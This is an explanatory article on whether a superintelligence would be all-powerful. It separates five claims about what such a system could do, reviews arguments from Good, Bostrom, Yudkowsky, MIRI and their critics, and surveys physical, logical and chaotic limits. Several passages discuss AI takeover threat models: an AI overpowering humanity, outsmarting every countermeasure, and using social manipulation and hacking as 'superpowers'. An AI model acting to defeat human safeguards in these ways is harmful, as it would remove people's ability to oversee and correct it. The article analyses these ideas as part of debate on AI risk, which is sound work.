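# Would a Superintelligence Be All-Powerful? Omnipotence Assumptions and the Limits on What Intelligence Can Achieve

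## What is the omnipotence assumption?

The omnipotence assumption is the premise, stated or unstated, that a superintelligent machine could quickly achieve any goal it set itself, or any goal the laws of physics allow. It usually appears as part of another argument, such as a forecast that advanced AI will cure every disease or a warning that no human defence against such a system could hold. Hardly anyone defends it as a separate claim. The dispute is about how much intelligence can achieve, which is a different question from what a superintelligence would want.

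A superintelligence is an AI that far surpasses the best human experts, and large organised groups of them, at nearly all cognitive tasks. Definitions vary. *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), an introduction for newcomers, requires only a mind much more intelligent than any human. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), requires a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and that finishes perhaps ten times sooner. *The Power of Intelligence*, by Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson of the research group AI Impacts, assumes arbitrarily high cognitive ability, limited only by physical law. This extreme definition is useful because anything such a mind could not do, no lesser mind could do either.

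These definitions compare a system with people or other minds, so even a perfect score would not settle how much the system can bring about in the world. Genewein and colleagues take their idea of intelligence from a measure that two of them, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, devised in 2007. It is an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score, though no computer could run it. Even AIXI can fail, because it has the best average without coming first at every task, and because it begins with no knowledge of its surroundings and has to learn about them by acting and watching what happens.

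### Five claims, one goal

People conflate at least five claims when they talk about what a superintelligence "could do". The table applies each claim to the same goal, ending human ageing.

| Claim | What it means for ageing | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| It could do anything | Ageing ends even if the laws of nature rule that out | Nothing could; one impossible goal refutes it |
| It could do anything physics allows | If a body that does not age is physically possible, people get one eventually | The absence of any law against it, and a route there from present technology |
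| It could do anything physics allows within a few years | People get one soon | A timetable for the experiments, manufacturing and treatment |
| It could do enough to overpower humanity | Nothing either way | A comparison with human defences |
| It could do more than humans can | Research on ageing gets further than people would have taken it | Results that people had tried for and missed |

Evidence is easiest to find for the most modest claim, that AI can exceed human ability. Genewein and colleagues list AI results from 2026 that include a proof of finite-time blow-up for the forced Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. These results are strong evidence for the claim in mathematics and code, but much weaker evidence about ageing. A mathematician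 can check a proof by reasoning alone, and a programmer can test a software flaw in seconds on the machine that contains it, but testing whether a treatment slows ageing requires giving it to a living thing and waiting.

Writers move most quickly when they step from "physics allows it" to "a superintelligence would do it". In Wait But Why's popular essay *Artificial Intelligence Revolution 2* (2015), for example, Tim Urban quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who observed that known laws rule out perpetual motion, whereas nothing yet found in biology makes death inevitable. That is decent evidence that ending ageing is possible, but it doesn't show how to repair an old body or how long it would take to learn. A few lines later, Urban describes a 60-year-old walking into an "age refresher" and leaving with the body of a 30-year-old. His reason is that a body is only atoms, and that a superintelligence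 would "presumably" find atoms easy to manipulate. That presumption is the omnipotence assumption, and Urban relies on it where his argument needs a method.

A claim with a deadline is harder to justify. Someone could be right that a superintelligence would eventually end ageing but wrong by a century about when. Even the DeepMind definition, which includes a tenfold gain in speed, covers only "virtually all" tasks, and a study that has to follow people for ten years could plausibly be an exception.

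The claim that an AI could overpower humanity is of a different kind, because it depends on what humans can do. Early humans hunted many large animals to extinction when they could cure hardly any of their own diseases. An AI might likewise defeat humanity and still be unable to keep anyone alive past 120. Conversely, an AI that ended ageing with the help of every hospital and drug company on Earth would not have shown that it could defeat them in a fight. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, that AI could pose the danger of such a defeat without being superintelligent.

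### Omniscience, headroom and the tech tree

Omniscience means knowing everything, including the future. In 1814, Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the classic description of an intellect that knows every force and the position of every particle, and so can predict the whole future. Heninger and Johnson use it to explain why people expect so much of a superintelligence: if the world is that regular, a good enough mind should be able to exploit the regularity everywhere. They then argue that no physical mind could be like the one Laplace described.

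Knowledge alone does not give an agent power. A mind that understood every process in an ageing cell would still need a person or machine to make the drug and deliver it. An agent can also control many things it cannot predict. For this reason, one reader of Heninger and Johnson's post objected that limits on forecasting put no useful limit on a superintelligence. People cannot forecast the weather far ahead, but they have found ways to cope with it, and a skilled pinball player keeps the ball out of the regions where its path becomes unpredictable. The objection shows that an agent can be very capable without being omniscient, but not that it could do anything.

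Headroom, a narrower idea than either, is how far performance at a task can rise above the best human level before it reaches a ceiling. Heninger and Johnson say it can be small because a task is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, as with tic-tac-toe, or because it is so hard that no mind could do it well. Nobody is close to perfect at treating ageing, so the open question there is how high the ceiling is, and Feynman's remark is a reason to think it is high. Another reader complained that the post blurred headroom with omniscience, and gave the example of an AI equivalent to ten trillion unusually able people, each running at a hundred times human speed, with robot bodies all over the world. Such a system would have enormous headroom over humanity but would still not know everything.

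The tech tree, an idea from strategy games, helps keep these claims apart. It is a diagram that shows technologies as points, with arrows running from each prerequisite to whatever it makes possible. In an article on what he calls the myth of superhuman AI, the essayist Kevin Kelly (2017) writes that nobody can learn what happens to subatomic particles just by thinking about them; physicists first have to build very large and intricate machines. On the tree, the collider comes before the discovery, and magnets, tunnels and a power supply come before the collider. If physics allows an end to ageing, then the tree has such a point somewhere, but that doesn't tell us how far away it is. The claim that a superintelligence would end ageing within a few years also assumes that the path from here is short, or that a superintelligence can travel it very fast.

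### Who holds the assumption?

Some people have come close to stating the assumption outright. Urban writes that a superintelligence "would likely be able to solve every problem in humanity", and gives climate change, cancer, hunger and death as examples. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in a blog post quoted in BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Talks AGI, AI Workers, And AI Superintelligence*, "With superintelligence, we can do anything else." The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects an AI to bring back his dead father. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), tiny robots would collect DNA from around the grave, and the AI would combine it with fifty boxes of papers and the memories of people who knew his father.

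Several of these statements claim less than they first seem to. Altman's next sentence is about speeding up scientific discovery, which Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI Shifts Attention to Superintelligence in 2025*, took to be his main example. Urban also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about superintelligence, who held that no problem is hard in itself, only hard for a given level of intelligence. Taken strictly, that is a claim about finding the answer. Even a cure for ageing that was obvious on paper would still have to be given to patients. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* shaped much of the debate, was more careful. In the passage Urban reproduces, he finds it hard to think of a problem a superintelligence could not solve "or at least help us solve", and when he comes to disease and poverty he gives it advanced nanotechnology. He therefore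 assumes that the machine is already far along the tech tree before it starts work on disease.

More often, it is a critic who attributes the assumption to someone else. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review of Bostrom's book that *Superintelligence 8* quotes, objected to the idea that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Kelly attributed five assumptions to people who fear a takeover by superhuman AI:

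- AI is already getting smarter than us, at an exponential rate.
- It will become a general-purpose intelligence like our own.
- Human intelligence can run on silicon.
- Intelligence can expand without limit.
- Once it has exploded, it can solve most of our problems.

Only the last is about what intelligence can achieve. Kelly calls it "thinkism", the fallacy that only a shortage of thinking holds back progress. He argues that experiments on living things take calendar time however clever the experimenter is. His other objections mostly concern whether a superintelligence will arise at all, and some have held up better than others. For example, he asked why humans might not already be at the maximum, a suggestion that is hard to sustain given the mathematics of 2026. Even at the time, *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply from Princeton's Center for Information Technology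 Policy, found his case unconvincing and considered it almost certain that machines would eventually surpass people. The charge of thinkism still stands because it applies even if a superintelligence does arise.

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technological progress, made a similar charge against those he calls the "prophets" of AI risk. In *Wizards and prophets of AI*, he writes that when asked what a superintelligence could do, they seem to answer "pretty much anything", as if intelligence approached omnipotence as it grew. In his view, the same belief lies behind the claim that every countermeasure must fail because the AI will outsmart it. Borrowing a point from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Crawford objects that this reply works equally well against any safeguard. He adds that Western empires owed their superiority over the peoples they met to the accumulated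 products of intelligence in science, infrastructure and wealth, and that an AI would not start with that advantage. A commenter answered that a general argument can still be valid, since you are in trouble if a cleverer opponent with more options is coming for you. That is fair, but it supports only the claim that an AI could overpower humanity, not that it could do "pretty much anything". Crawford decided not to publish the draft as it stood, and in *Jason’s links and tweets, 2023-04-05* he described it and a related thread as "half-baked, outdated thoughts".

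The assumption can also shape the thinking of people who don't believe it. Wulfsohn (2018), in *The tyranny of the god scenario*, describes this happening to him. In the "god scenario", an intelligence explosion (rapid growth in AI ability driven by AI itself) suddenly produces a machine with complete power over humanity. If asked, Wulfsohn would have put the chance at "certainly much less than 50%", yet the scenario dominated his ideas and his sense of what he wanted to work on. He acknowledged slower or more manageable futures but gave them little real attention. He had met the idea in Urban's essay, and he attributes its influence on him to the vivid prose, his taste for science fiction and the high value he places on intelligence. That influence weakened when his research on AI safety as a global public good made him picture other futures concretely, though he still considers the god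 scenario a real possibility. His account is one man's introspection, and he says he has no basis for concluding that the scenario's influence has led others into bad decisions. Still, it suggests that people's stated probabilities may not show how much the assumption guides them.

Most of the writers whom critics accuse of assuming omnipotence would reject the assumption in its literal form. A commenter on Wulfsohn's essay said that most people then working on catastrophic risk from AI did not believe in an extreme version of the god scenario, and that outsiders often didn't realise this. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect AI to speed up research enormously, yet they write in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a superintelligence with the right goals could solve some of the problems ahead "but not all of them", partly because some will arrive before it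 does. An argument against literal omnipotence therefore applies to very few people. A better test of a particular argument is whether it still holds once its author has to say which of the five claims it uses.

The DeepMind report states that superintelligence "is neither omniscient nor omnipotent", although its authors are far from sceptical about AI. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if collectives of AI systems are counted, and they cannot rule out that progress will keep accelerating. *Superintelligence FAQ* reports that Legg, one of the report's authors, once described superintelligent AI as "something approaching absolute power". The two statements are compatible if "power" here means power over people.

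They are agnostic about whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, upload human brains or restore the pre-industrial climate. They list known limits, such as the speed of light and the time it takes to build things, but concede that these don't easily yield a prediction about any of the three goals. Their position leaves open the possibility of a cure for ageing within a few years of the first superintelligence.

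## Why think a superintelligence could do almost anything?

Several writers have defended premises that lead most of the way to the omnipotence assumption. Their combined case runs as follows:

1. Intelligence is the source of human power over other animals and over nature.
2. Machines can become far more intelligent than people, because they can think faster, run as many copies and design their own successors.
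3. Physics allows far better technology than anyone has yet built.
4. A shortage of good thinking is the main thing that slows technology down.
5. A superintelligence would therefore push technology close to the limits of physics, and would do so soon.

The idea that machines will design better machines is the oldest part of the case. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Designing machines is intellectual work, so this machine could design a better one, and that one could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He suggested it would be worth a "megakeynes",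 a million times the value of the economist John Maynard Keynes to the world, which had been estimated at £100 billion or more. He admitted that "the sign is uncertain", meaning the machine's value could be negative.

Good's reasoning covers design, but someone still has to build what the machine designs. If each generation needs new chip factories, the explosion can go no faster than they can be built. Even in pure software, a lot depends on what Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* calls the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much ability a mind gains by using its ability to improve itself. If every round yields less than the one before, progress can level off. Genewein and colleagues consider sustained runaway growth a strong assumption, because friction usually slows growth in finite systems long before that point, but they add that nobody knows when this would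 happen to AI. Good himself predicted something well short of omnipotence. He thought the machines would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and would create social problems that they might also be able to solve.

### Humans and chimpanzees

The best evidence that intelligence brings power is our own species. In his essay *The Power of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines how early humans might have looked to an outsider. They were soft creatures without claws, armour or venom, in a world with no metal tools. The outsider would have thought it absurd that they could ever melt iron, because their bodies produce too little heat, or alter DNA, because their fingers are too big. Yet one ability, intelligence, gave people fire, wheat, aeroplanes and the end of smallpox. Yudkowsky gives a similar reply to anyone who asks where an AI would get money, which is that the first humans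 had none either and people invented it.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) also attributes human dominance to mental faculties only slightly better than those of other animals, and infers that a much more intelligent entity could be extremely powerful. He suggests that the gap between a superintelligence and a person may be more like the gap between a person and a beetle than the gap between a genius and an average person.

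The comparison's weak point is that people did none of this with brains alone. Someone born 50,000 years ago had much the same brain as an astronaut but had no metal, writing or farms. In between, each generation kept what earlier ones had learned and added to it. Bostrom allows for this, since he thinks intelligence helped largely by letting people pass on culture more efficiently. But a participant in *Superintelligence 8*, part of an online reading group on his book, asked why general intelligence should be credited when a specific talent for storing and sharing information might explain the same history. Another thought that a human of 20,000 years ago was closer in capability to a chimpanzee than to a modern person with the internet. A third pointed out that Stone Age people had already spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. Intelligence apparently gave humans an early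 advantage, which culture then multiplied over thousands of years.

An AI would not have to repeat those years. Today's language models learn from a large part of what people have written, so an AI starts with the culture that early humans lacked. In this respect, the comparison with chimpanzees understates its position. But it inherits only what people have already found out, and those discoveries took a great deal of tool-making and failed attempts as well as thought.

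*Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Davis's (2014) review of Bostrom's book, raised a different problem. Brains had grown by a much larger amount before humans appeared, without a comparable gain in power. Davis asked what would follow if a supercomputer compared to us as an elephant does to a mouse, since the elephant has a far bigger brain but doesn't rule over mice. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, argues that machines could outdo people by far larger margins than one mammal outdoes another. It adds that evolution would have struggled to produce anything similar, so we can learn little from the absence of such minds in nature. This is a good answer, but its main evidence is no longer the history of our species but the particular advantages of computers.

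### Speed, copies and superpowers

Speed is the easiest of those advantages to quantify. Good expected computers to reach a pulse rate about a million times the brain's. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) gives a figure of at least ten million, based on how fast transistors switch compared with how fast neurons fire. MIRI's reply to Davis considers a group of AI scientists with a millionfold advantage, who could make roughly 115 years of intellectual progress in an hour. At that rate, a day would yield about 2,700 years of progress, and three months about 250,000.

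These figures assume that an advantage in the speed of components carries over to thought. It may not, because billions of neurons work at the same time, and a computer that has to do the equivalent operations one after another loses much of that advantage. For this reason, Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably need to do a huge amount of work in parallel. Still, AI systems already write text and code far faster than any person, so the advantage is likely to be large even if a million times is too high.

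Davis objected that running faster only saves time, because a machine ten times slower can do all the same things if you wait ten times as long. MIRI replied that saving time is exactly the kind of ability to worry about. Both are right, since speed matters enormously in a contest or against a deadline but doesn't change what a mind could eventually achieve. Speed therefore supports the word "soon" in the conclusion, but not "close to the limits of physics".

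Even "soon" needs care, because a century of human progress included a century of experiments. MIRI concedes in a footnote that if a breakthrough requires a massive particle accelerator, the resources to build it may matter more than how fast the AI thinks. The same problem affects MIRI's main illustration, in which a person sent back a thousand years with all the modern knowledge and technology they wanted could conceivably come to dominate that world. The traveller arrives with the equipment, but an AI would have to make it or get someone to make it.

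Copying may be a bigger advantage than speed. A human expert takes decades to train, and the expertise is lost when the expert dies. Genewein and colleagues point out that anyone with the hardware can duplicate an AI exactly, including everything it has learned, and can pause or restart the copies. They estimate that effective computing power (which combines more chips, better chips and more efficient programs) grows about tenfold a year. Another decade of that growth would multiply it by ten billion, enough in principle to replace each AI running today with more AIs than there are people. Copies can also pool their experience, in some cases by directly sharing the changes that learning makes to their networks. But Genewein and colleagues note that an AI that only watches recordings of another's decisions may not learn enough about cause and effect to make such decisions well itself. Identical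 copies are also likely to share the same blind spots.

What could all this ability be used for? Bostrom thought test scores would be little help in answering that. If someone established that an AI had an IQ of 6,455, he wrote, we would still have no idea what it could actually do. He listed six "cognitive superpowers" instead:

- improving its own intelligence
- strategic planning
- social manipulation
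- hacking
- technology research
- economically productive work

As *Superintelligence 8* explains, an AI has one of these superpowers only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation at the relevant task. A superintelligence would have all six, and an AI that began with only the first could use it to acquire the others.

The list describes well what would make an AI dangerous or useful, but it isn't evidence that a superintelligence could do almost anything. An AI has the technology superpower if it outdoes everyone else at research, but that doesn't tell us how much research a given technology needs. Bostrom himself doubted that engineering talent alone would be enough for an engineering AI, which might also have to deal with unexpected malfunctions and obtain its materials.

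### How far could technology go?

The safest of the five premises is probably that present technology is nowhere near its limits. A civilisation reaches technological maturity when it has developed nearly every capability physics permits. No human probe has yet reached another star, but Bostrom calculates that a mature civilisation could send self-copying probes to about 6 × 10¹⁸ stars at half the speed of light before the expansion of the universe put the rest out of reach.

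People usually cite living cells as evidence that very advanced machines are possible. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, is a programmable factory far too small to see, and some bacteria can copy themselves in under an hour. Since bacteria exist, nobody can rule out tiny self-copying machines as physically impossible. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares include artificial ribosomes among the technologies in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They note in an online supplement, *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, that human researchers are already trying to make such ribosomes.

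Cells are much weaker evidence about how to build such machines, or how quickly it could be done. Cells evolved over billions of years, each one comes from an earlier cell, and they work with a narrow range of materials under conditions that suit them. Molecular nanotechnology would have to do much more, building many kinds of object with atomic precision. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) makes a similar point about fruit flies, whose numbers can double in days. They prove that physical things can multiply that fast, but nobody knows whether an AI's factories would.

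Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know which machines a superintelligence would build. The devices at the end of their book, which include computers the size of stars and equipment for pulling hydrogen out of stars to use as fuel, are guesses. Yudkowsky and Soares are more confident that a superintelligence's technology would end up close to the limits of physical possibility, though they don't say when. We can be surer of an endpoint than of the route, as when we predict that a marble dropped into a bowl will come to rest at the bottom. But the marble has a clear way down, and people disagree about whether technology has a clear path to those limits. In the same supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that how close a superintelligence gets to the limits doesn't matter, because the chapter is meant to convey the scale of what is at stake.

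Bostrom argues that an agent could plot a safe course to every technology useful for its goals if it already controlled a machine for building with molecules and faced no intelligent opposition. He argues that a patient civilisation that avoided destroying itself could do the same from a fairly modest starting point, and *Superintelligence 8* gives human intelligence as an example of a sufficient level. On this view, humanity could also reach technological maturity if it stayed united and careful for long enough, but a superintelligence would get there faster.

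The forecaster Ajeya Cotra expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to be developing "truly sci-fi technologies", such as molecular nanotechnology and spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light, a year or two after they begin inventing. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, quotes her forecast and finds it quite plausible that AI would improve very quickly once it had automated AI research. But the forecast also depends on a shortage of excellent workers being the main obstacle to new technology, and Epoch AI complains that hardly anyone has worked out how hard these technologies would be to develop.

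A one-tonne spacecraft at 99% of the speed of light would have about 5.5 × 10²⁰ joules of kinetic energy, which is close to what humanity uses in a year. The solar system has far more energy than that, as Bostrom points out, but someone would first have to build the power supply and the launcher. Cotra's forecast is fairly easy to believe if "developing" a spacecraft means producing a sound design, but if it means launching one, the forecast depends on how fast AI could expand industry.

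The argument therefore depends mainly on the premise that thinking is the bottleneck. Bostrom (2009), in a short essay also called *Superintelligence*, defends a version of this premise. He suggests that human brain power is arguably the chief limit on the pace of civilisation, because every invention and theory has had to pass through a human mind. This shows that thinking is necessary, but not that it is the slowest step, since inventions such as aeroplanes also have to be built. People disagree about how much other work thinking could replace. At one extreme, Yudkowsky has claimed that a superintelligence watching a video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity by the third frame.

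The premise looks strongest for tasks that consist almost entirely of thinking. In *The Power of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines someone promising a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, along with a visit to Mars and cures for cancer and ageing. He thought the list would sound wrong to people because they underestimate how much a single ability, intelligence, can do. But of these, only the proof could come from thinking alone.

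### Foreseeing a win without the moves

People who think a superintelligence could do almost anything often use a comparison to chess when asked how it would do so. A beginner can't predict the moves of Stockfish, the strongest chess program, because anyone who could would play as well as it does, but the beginner can still be sure of losing. In the same way, people might foresee that a superintelligence would achieve its goals without being able to say how. Bostrom likewise writes that a superintelligence could probably find a better plan than any human can, so a scenario that people invent gives only a lower bound on how quickly and efficiently it could succeed.

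The reasoning is sound for chess, where the confidence comes from ratings based on games that people and programs have already played. Under the standard rating formula, a player who is *d* points stronger can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) per game, counting a draw as half a point. A 400-point lead gives an expected score of about 0.91, and an 800-point lead gives 0.99. Nobody has a comparable record for superintelligences trying to cure diseases or build spacecraft, and Bostrom himself says that chess-style ratings would be no use for measuring one.

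Chess also rewards skill unusually well. Both sides know all the rules and can see every piece, so Stockfish can work out exactly what position any sequence of moves would produce. Both sides also start with equal forces. If Stockfish has only its king left against a king and queen, a competent amateur will beat it every time, because even a perfect player would have no good moves. A superintelligence that started with little equipment, in a world it only partly understood, might be in a strong position or a hopeless one depending on its goal, and we couldn't tell which from its intelligence alone.

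The chess comparison also suits some goals better than others. Stockfish beats people because they make mistakes, but a scientist studying an ageing cell has no opponent whose mistakes could help. The comparison therefore gives more support to the claim that an AI could defeat humanity than to the claim that it could do anything physics allows. Yudkowsky and Soares also seem to see the contest with humanity as the main point. Their chapter on the complaint about impossible science-fiction technology is titled "We'd Lose", according to *Resources for Chapter 6* on the book's website.

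A defender can reply that the real world offers more moves than a chessboard, including some that nobody yet knows are possible. Yudkowsky's imaginary outsider would have been wrong about DNA for this reason. This is a good argument against declaring something impossible because no one can see how to do it, but it doesn't show that there is an undiscovered way to do it in any particular case. For example, people spent centuries trying to build a machine that runs forever without fuel, which turned out to be impossible.

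This leads critics to complain that "it would find a way" is impossible to test, because a defender can always answer that a better mind would see past any obstacle they name. The complaint is fair when the claim has no limits, since no failure by a weaker system could count against it. Defenders answer it best by making a more limited claim. MIRI says that Bostrom never argued for omnipotence, and that an AI "need not be magical or all-powerful" to have the kind of advantage over humans that humans have over chimpanzees. Defenders can also point to the board game Go. MIRI's *The Problem* says that within a year, AI went from never having won a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with no knowledge of human play, became far better than any person in three days. These results are good evidence that human ability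 is not the upper limit, but a computer can play Go against itself millions of times, and few problems in biology or engineering allow that.

Epoch AI proposes a way to make the larger claims testable too. Researchers would choose one technology and define it precisely, specify how many AIs there are and what equipment they control, and then estimate how long the work would take. This is a form of exploratory engineering, which uses known physics to work out what a future technology could do and how people might develop it. In one past success, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first got to space. Epoch AI admits that it chose successful examples, and the method's record might look much worse if all the failures were counted.

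The method avoids having to guess what a superintelligence would think of. If a billion AIs at the level of top human experts could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too. Failure by the expert-level AIs would prove less, because smarter ones might find a route they had missed. To refute the claim completely, a sceptic would need to show a limit that holds for every possible mind.

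## What can no mind do, however intelligent?

Some limits hold for every possible mind because they follow from physics, logic or mathematics. Genewein and colleagues list six kinds. Fundamental physics limits how fast and how densely anything can compute. Events in the world run in real time, so a mind must wait for any process it can't simulate. Building things takes time and energy, and some logically possible arrangements of matter could never exist in a finite space. Nobody can measure or control the world with perfect precision. Some problems would take an impractical amount of computation, and others have no general method of solution.

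Any one of these limits rules out literal omnipotence. How much each would hold back a superintelligence with a practical goal depends on how far away the limit is and whether there is a way around it.

### Physical bounds on computing

No signal can travel faster than light, which already matters inside computers. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) point out in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that light travels only 16 centimetres during one clock cycle of the H100, an Nvidia chip for AI. Larger computers have longer delays. Sandberg (1999) calculated in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* that a ball of solid diamond could have a radius of about 9,760 kilometres before its own gravity crushed it. Light would take 65 milliseconds, or about 120 million H100 clock cycles, to cross a computer that big. Such a computer could still be enormously capable,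 but its parts would have to work alone for long stretches, so it might resemble an organisation more than a single thinker.

Computing also uses energy. According to a principle the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961, erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) gives this as about 2.8 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 20°C. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* traces the heat to the basic laws of motion, which never take two different starting states to the same end state, so information cannot vanish. When a computer resets a bit to 0 whatever its earlier value, the record of that value must go elsewhere, and it usually ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

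A computer could in principle avoid this limit by using only steps that erase nothing. Swapping 0 and 1 is one such step, because a second swap restores the original, so in principle it need not release any heat. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that reversible steps like this one are enough for any computation. Sandberg notes that even such a computer would have to correct errors, which would still use energy.

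Today's chips use far more energy than Landauer's minimum. Switching one logic gate takes between 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹³ joules, according to figures collected by Ho and colleagues, which is roughly 36,000 to 36 million times the minimum for one bit. Engineers could not close the whole gap with today's kind of chip, because transistors need extra energy to be reliable and the wires between them also use energy. Ho and colleagues estimate that such chips could become about two hundred times more efficient than those of 2023. A superintelligence would need a different kind of hardware to exceed that.

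Physics limits how fast any computer can run, but the limit is high enough to leave plenty of room for a superintelligence. A physical system needs a minimum time to change from one state to a clearly different one, and the less energy it has, the longer that minimum is. In the 1960s, Hans Bremermann used this kind of reasoning to argue that a kilogram of matter could process at most about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second. Lloyd reports several criticisms of Bremermann's derivation but gets a similar figure from a later theorem, which allows a system with energy *E* at most 2*E*/πħ operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. If the entire mass of a one-kilogram computer counts as energy, the maximum is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰. An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second. Even if each of those counts as a thousand elementary steps, Lloyd's limit is about 5 × 10³² times higher.

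The Bekenstein bound limits memory, just as Bremermann's limit restricts processing speed. Quantum uncertainty makes it impossible to tell very similar states apart, so a region of radius *R* that contains energy *E* can hold at most 2π*ER*/(ħ*c* ln 2) bits, where *c* is the speed of light. Sandberg calculates a maximum of 44 bits for a proton and about four million for a hydrogen atom. The formula gives about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits for a kilogram of matter in a one-litre sphere, but Sandberg says that thermodynamics sets a much stricter limit in practice. That limit is about 2 × 10³¹ bits for light with the energy equivalent of a kilogram in the same volume.

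Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, gave fundamental limits as one reason to doubt that machine intelligence would ever undergo runaway growth, and saw little reason to assume that those limits lie far beyond human intelligence. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replied that the limits may be too far off to matter in practice. The figures for raw computing power clearly support Yampolskiy, but they don't measure how much more a mind could achieve with that power.

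### Problems with no general method

More hardware doesn't help with an undecidable problem, which is one that no single method can answer correctly in every case. The best-known example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose someone wrote a program H that always answered correctly. A programmer could then write another program, D, that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts. D runs forever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will run forever. H is wrong about D either way, so no such H can exist.

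This argument, which goes back to Alan Turing in 1936, holds however clever H is. It applies to any mind that a computer could simulate, and most scientists think that includes every mind that could physically exist.

Kurt Gödel found a related limit on proof. If a set of axioms is consistent, strong enough for arithmetic and simple enough for a program to list, there are true statements that nobody can prove from those axioms. One example uses the Busy Beaver number BB(*n*), the largest number of steps that a very simple computer with *n* internal states can take before it stops, leaving out computers that never stop. In 2016, Scott Aaronson and Adam Yedidia showed that the standard axioms of set theory cannot settle the value of BB(8000). Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, reports that a rapid series of AI-assisted improvements had brought this down to BB(230)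 by October 2026. Better reasoning has shown that the limit applies to smaller computers than anyone had proved before.

These limits rarely get in the way of practical work. An engineer who needs a program that stops only has to write one that she can prove will stop. She doesn't need a method that works for every possible program. Yampolskiy likewise argues that a system could be superintelligent without solving any undecidable problem, since solvable problems exist at every level of difficulty.

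### Chaos and the forecast horizon

Imperfect measurement is a more practical difficulty. It limits how much anyone can learn from data, and in some systems it also limits how far ahead anyone can see. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, base their answer to Laplace on chaos, in which small errors grow exponentially. If a forecast starts with an error δ that grows at a rate λ, the error after time *t* is δe^(λ*t*). The forecast stops being useful when this reaches Δ, the largest error the forecaster can accept. That happens at

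*t* ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

Better measurements add little prediction time, because that time grows with the logarithm of the measurements' precision. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely adds about ten doublings, or twenty days. A second thousandfold improvement adds another twenty. An improvement of ten trillion times, roughly the ratio of a kilometre to the width of an atom, would add less than three months. Heninger and Johnson add that quantum uncertainty guarantees some error at the atomic scale, so no mind could start with δ at zero.

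The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the weather may be harder still to predict. The formula assumes that errors grow at the same rate whatever their size, but small swirls of air change much faster than weather systems the size of a continent. An error in the smallest swirls soon spoils the forecast for slightly larger ones, and then for still larger ones. If the first improvement in detail adds five days to the forecast, the next adds two and a half, and each later one adds half as much as the one before, all the improvements together can never add more than ten days. The weather would then have a fixed horizon that better measurement could approach but never pass. Whether the real atmosphere is like this depends on the balance of energy between large and small swirls, and nobody has proved that it is.

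In 2023, Heninger and Johnson wrote that after about ten days, historical averages predict the weather better than simulations do. GenCast, an AI model that Google DeepMind published in 2024, gives probabilities for the weather up to fifteen days ahead, which is close to the limit of about two weeks that meteorologists often quote.

Some facts about a chaotic system remain easy to predict. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence could make such statistical predictions better than people can, but they warn that in some systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably. They suspect that chaos makes some human behaviour impossible to predict, and think it could make a faithful software copy of a brain very difficult or even impossible. One reader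 replied that a machine could use random numbers in place of the brain's chaos and still do everything useful that a brain does. That seems right for building an intelligent machine, but such a machine couldn't predict what a particular person will do next week.

### Control without prediction

An agent can control things it cannot predict, as in the pinball example. Another reader of the essay proposed one way to do this, which is to choose a plan that doesn't depend on unpredictable events. For example, a farmer who builds a greenhouse doesn't need to know when the first frost will come.

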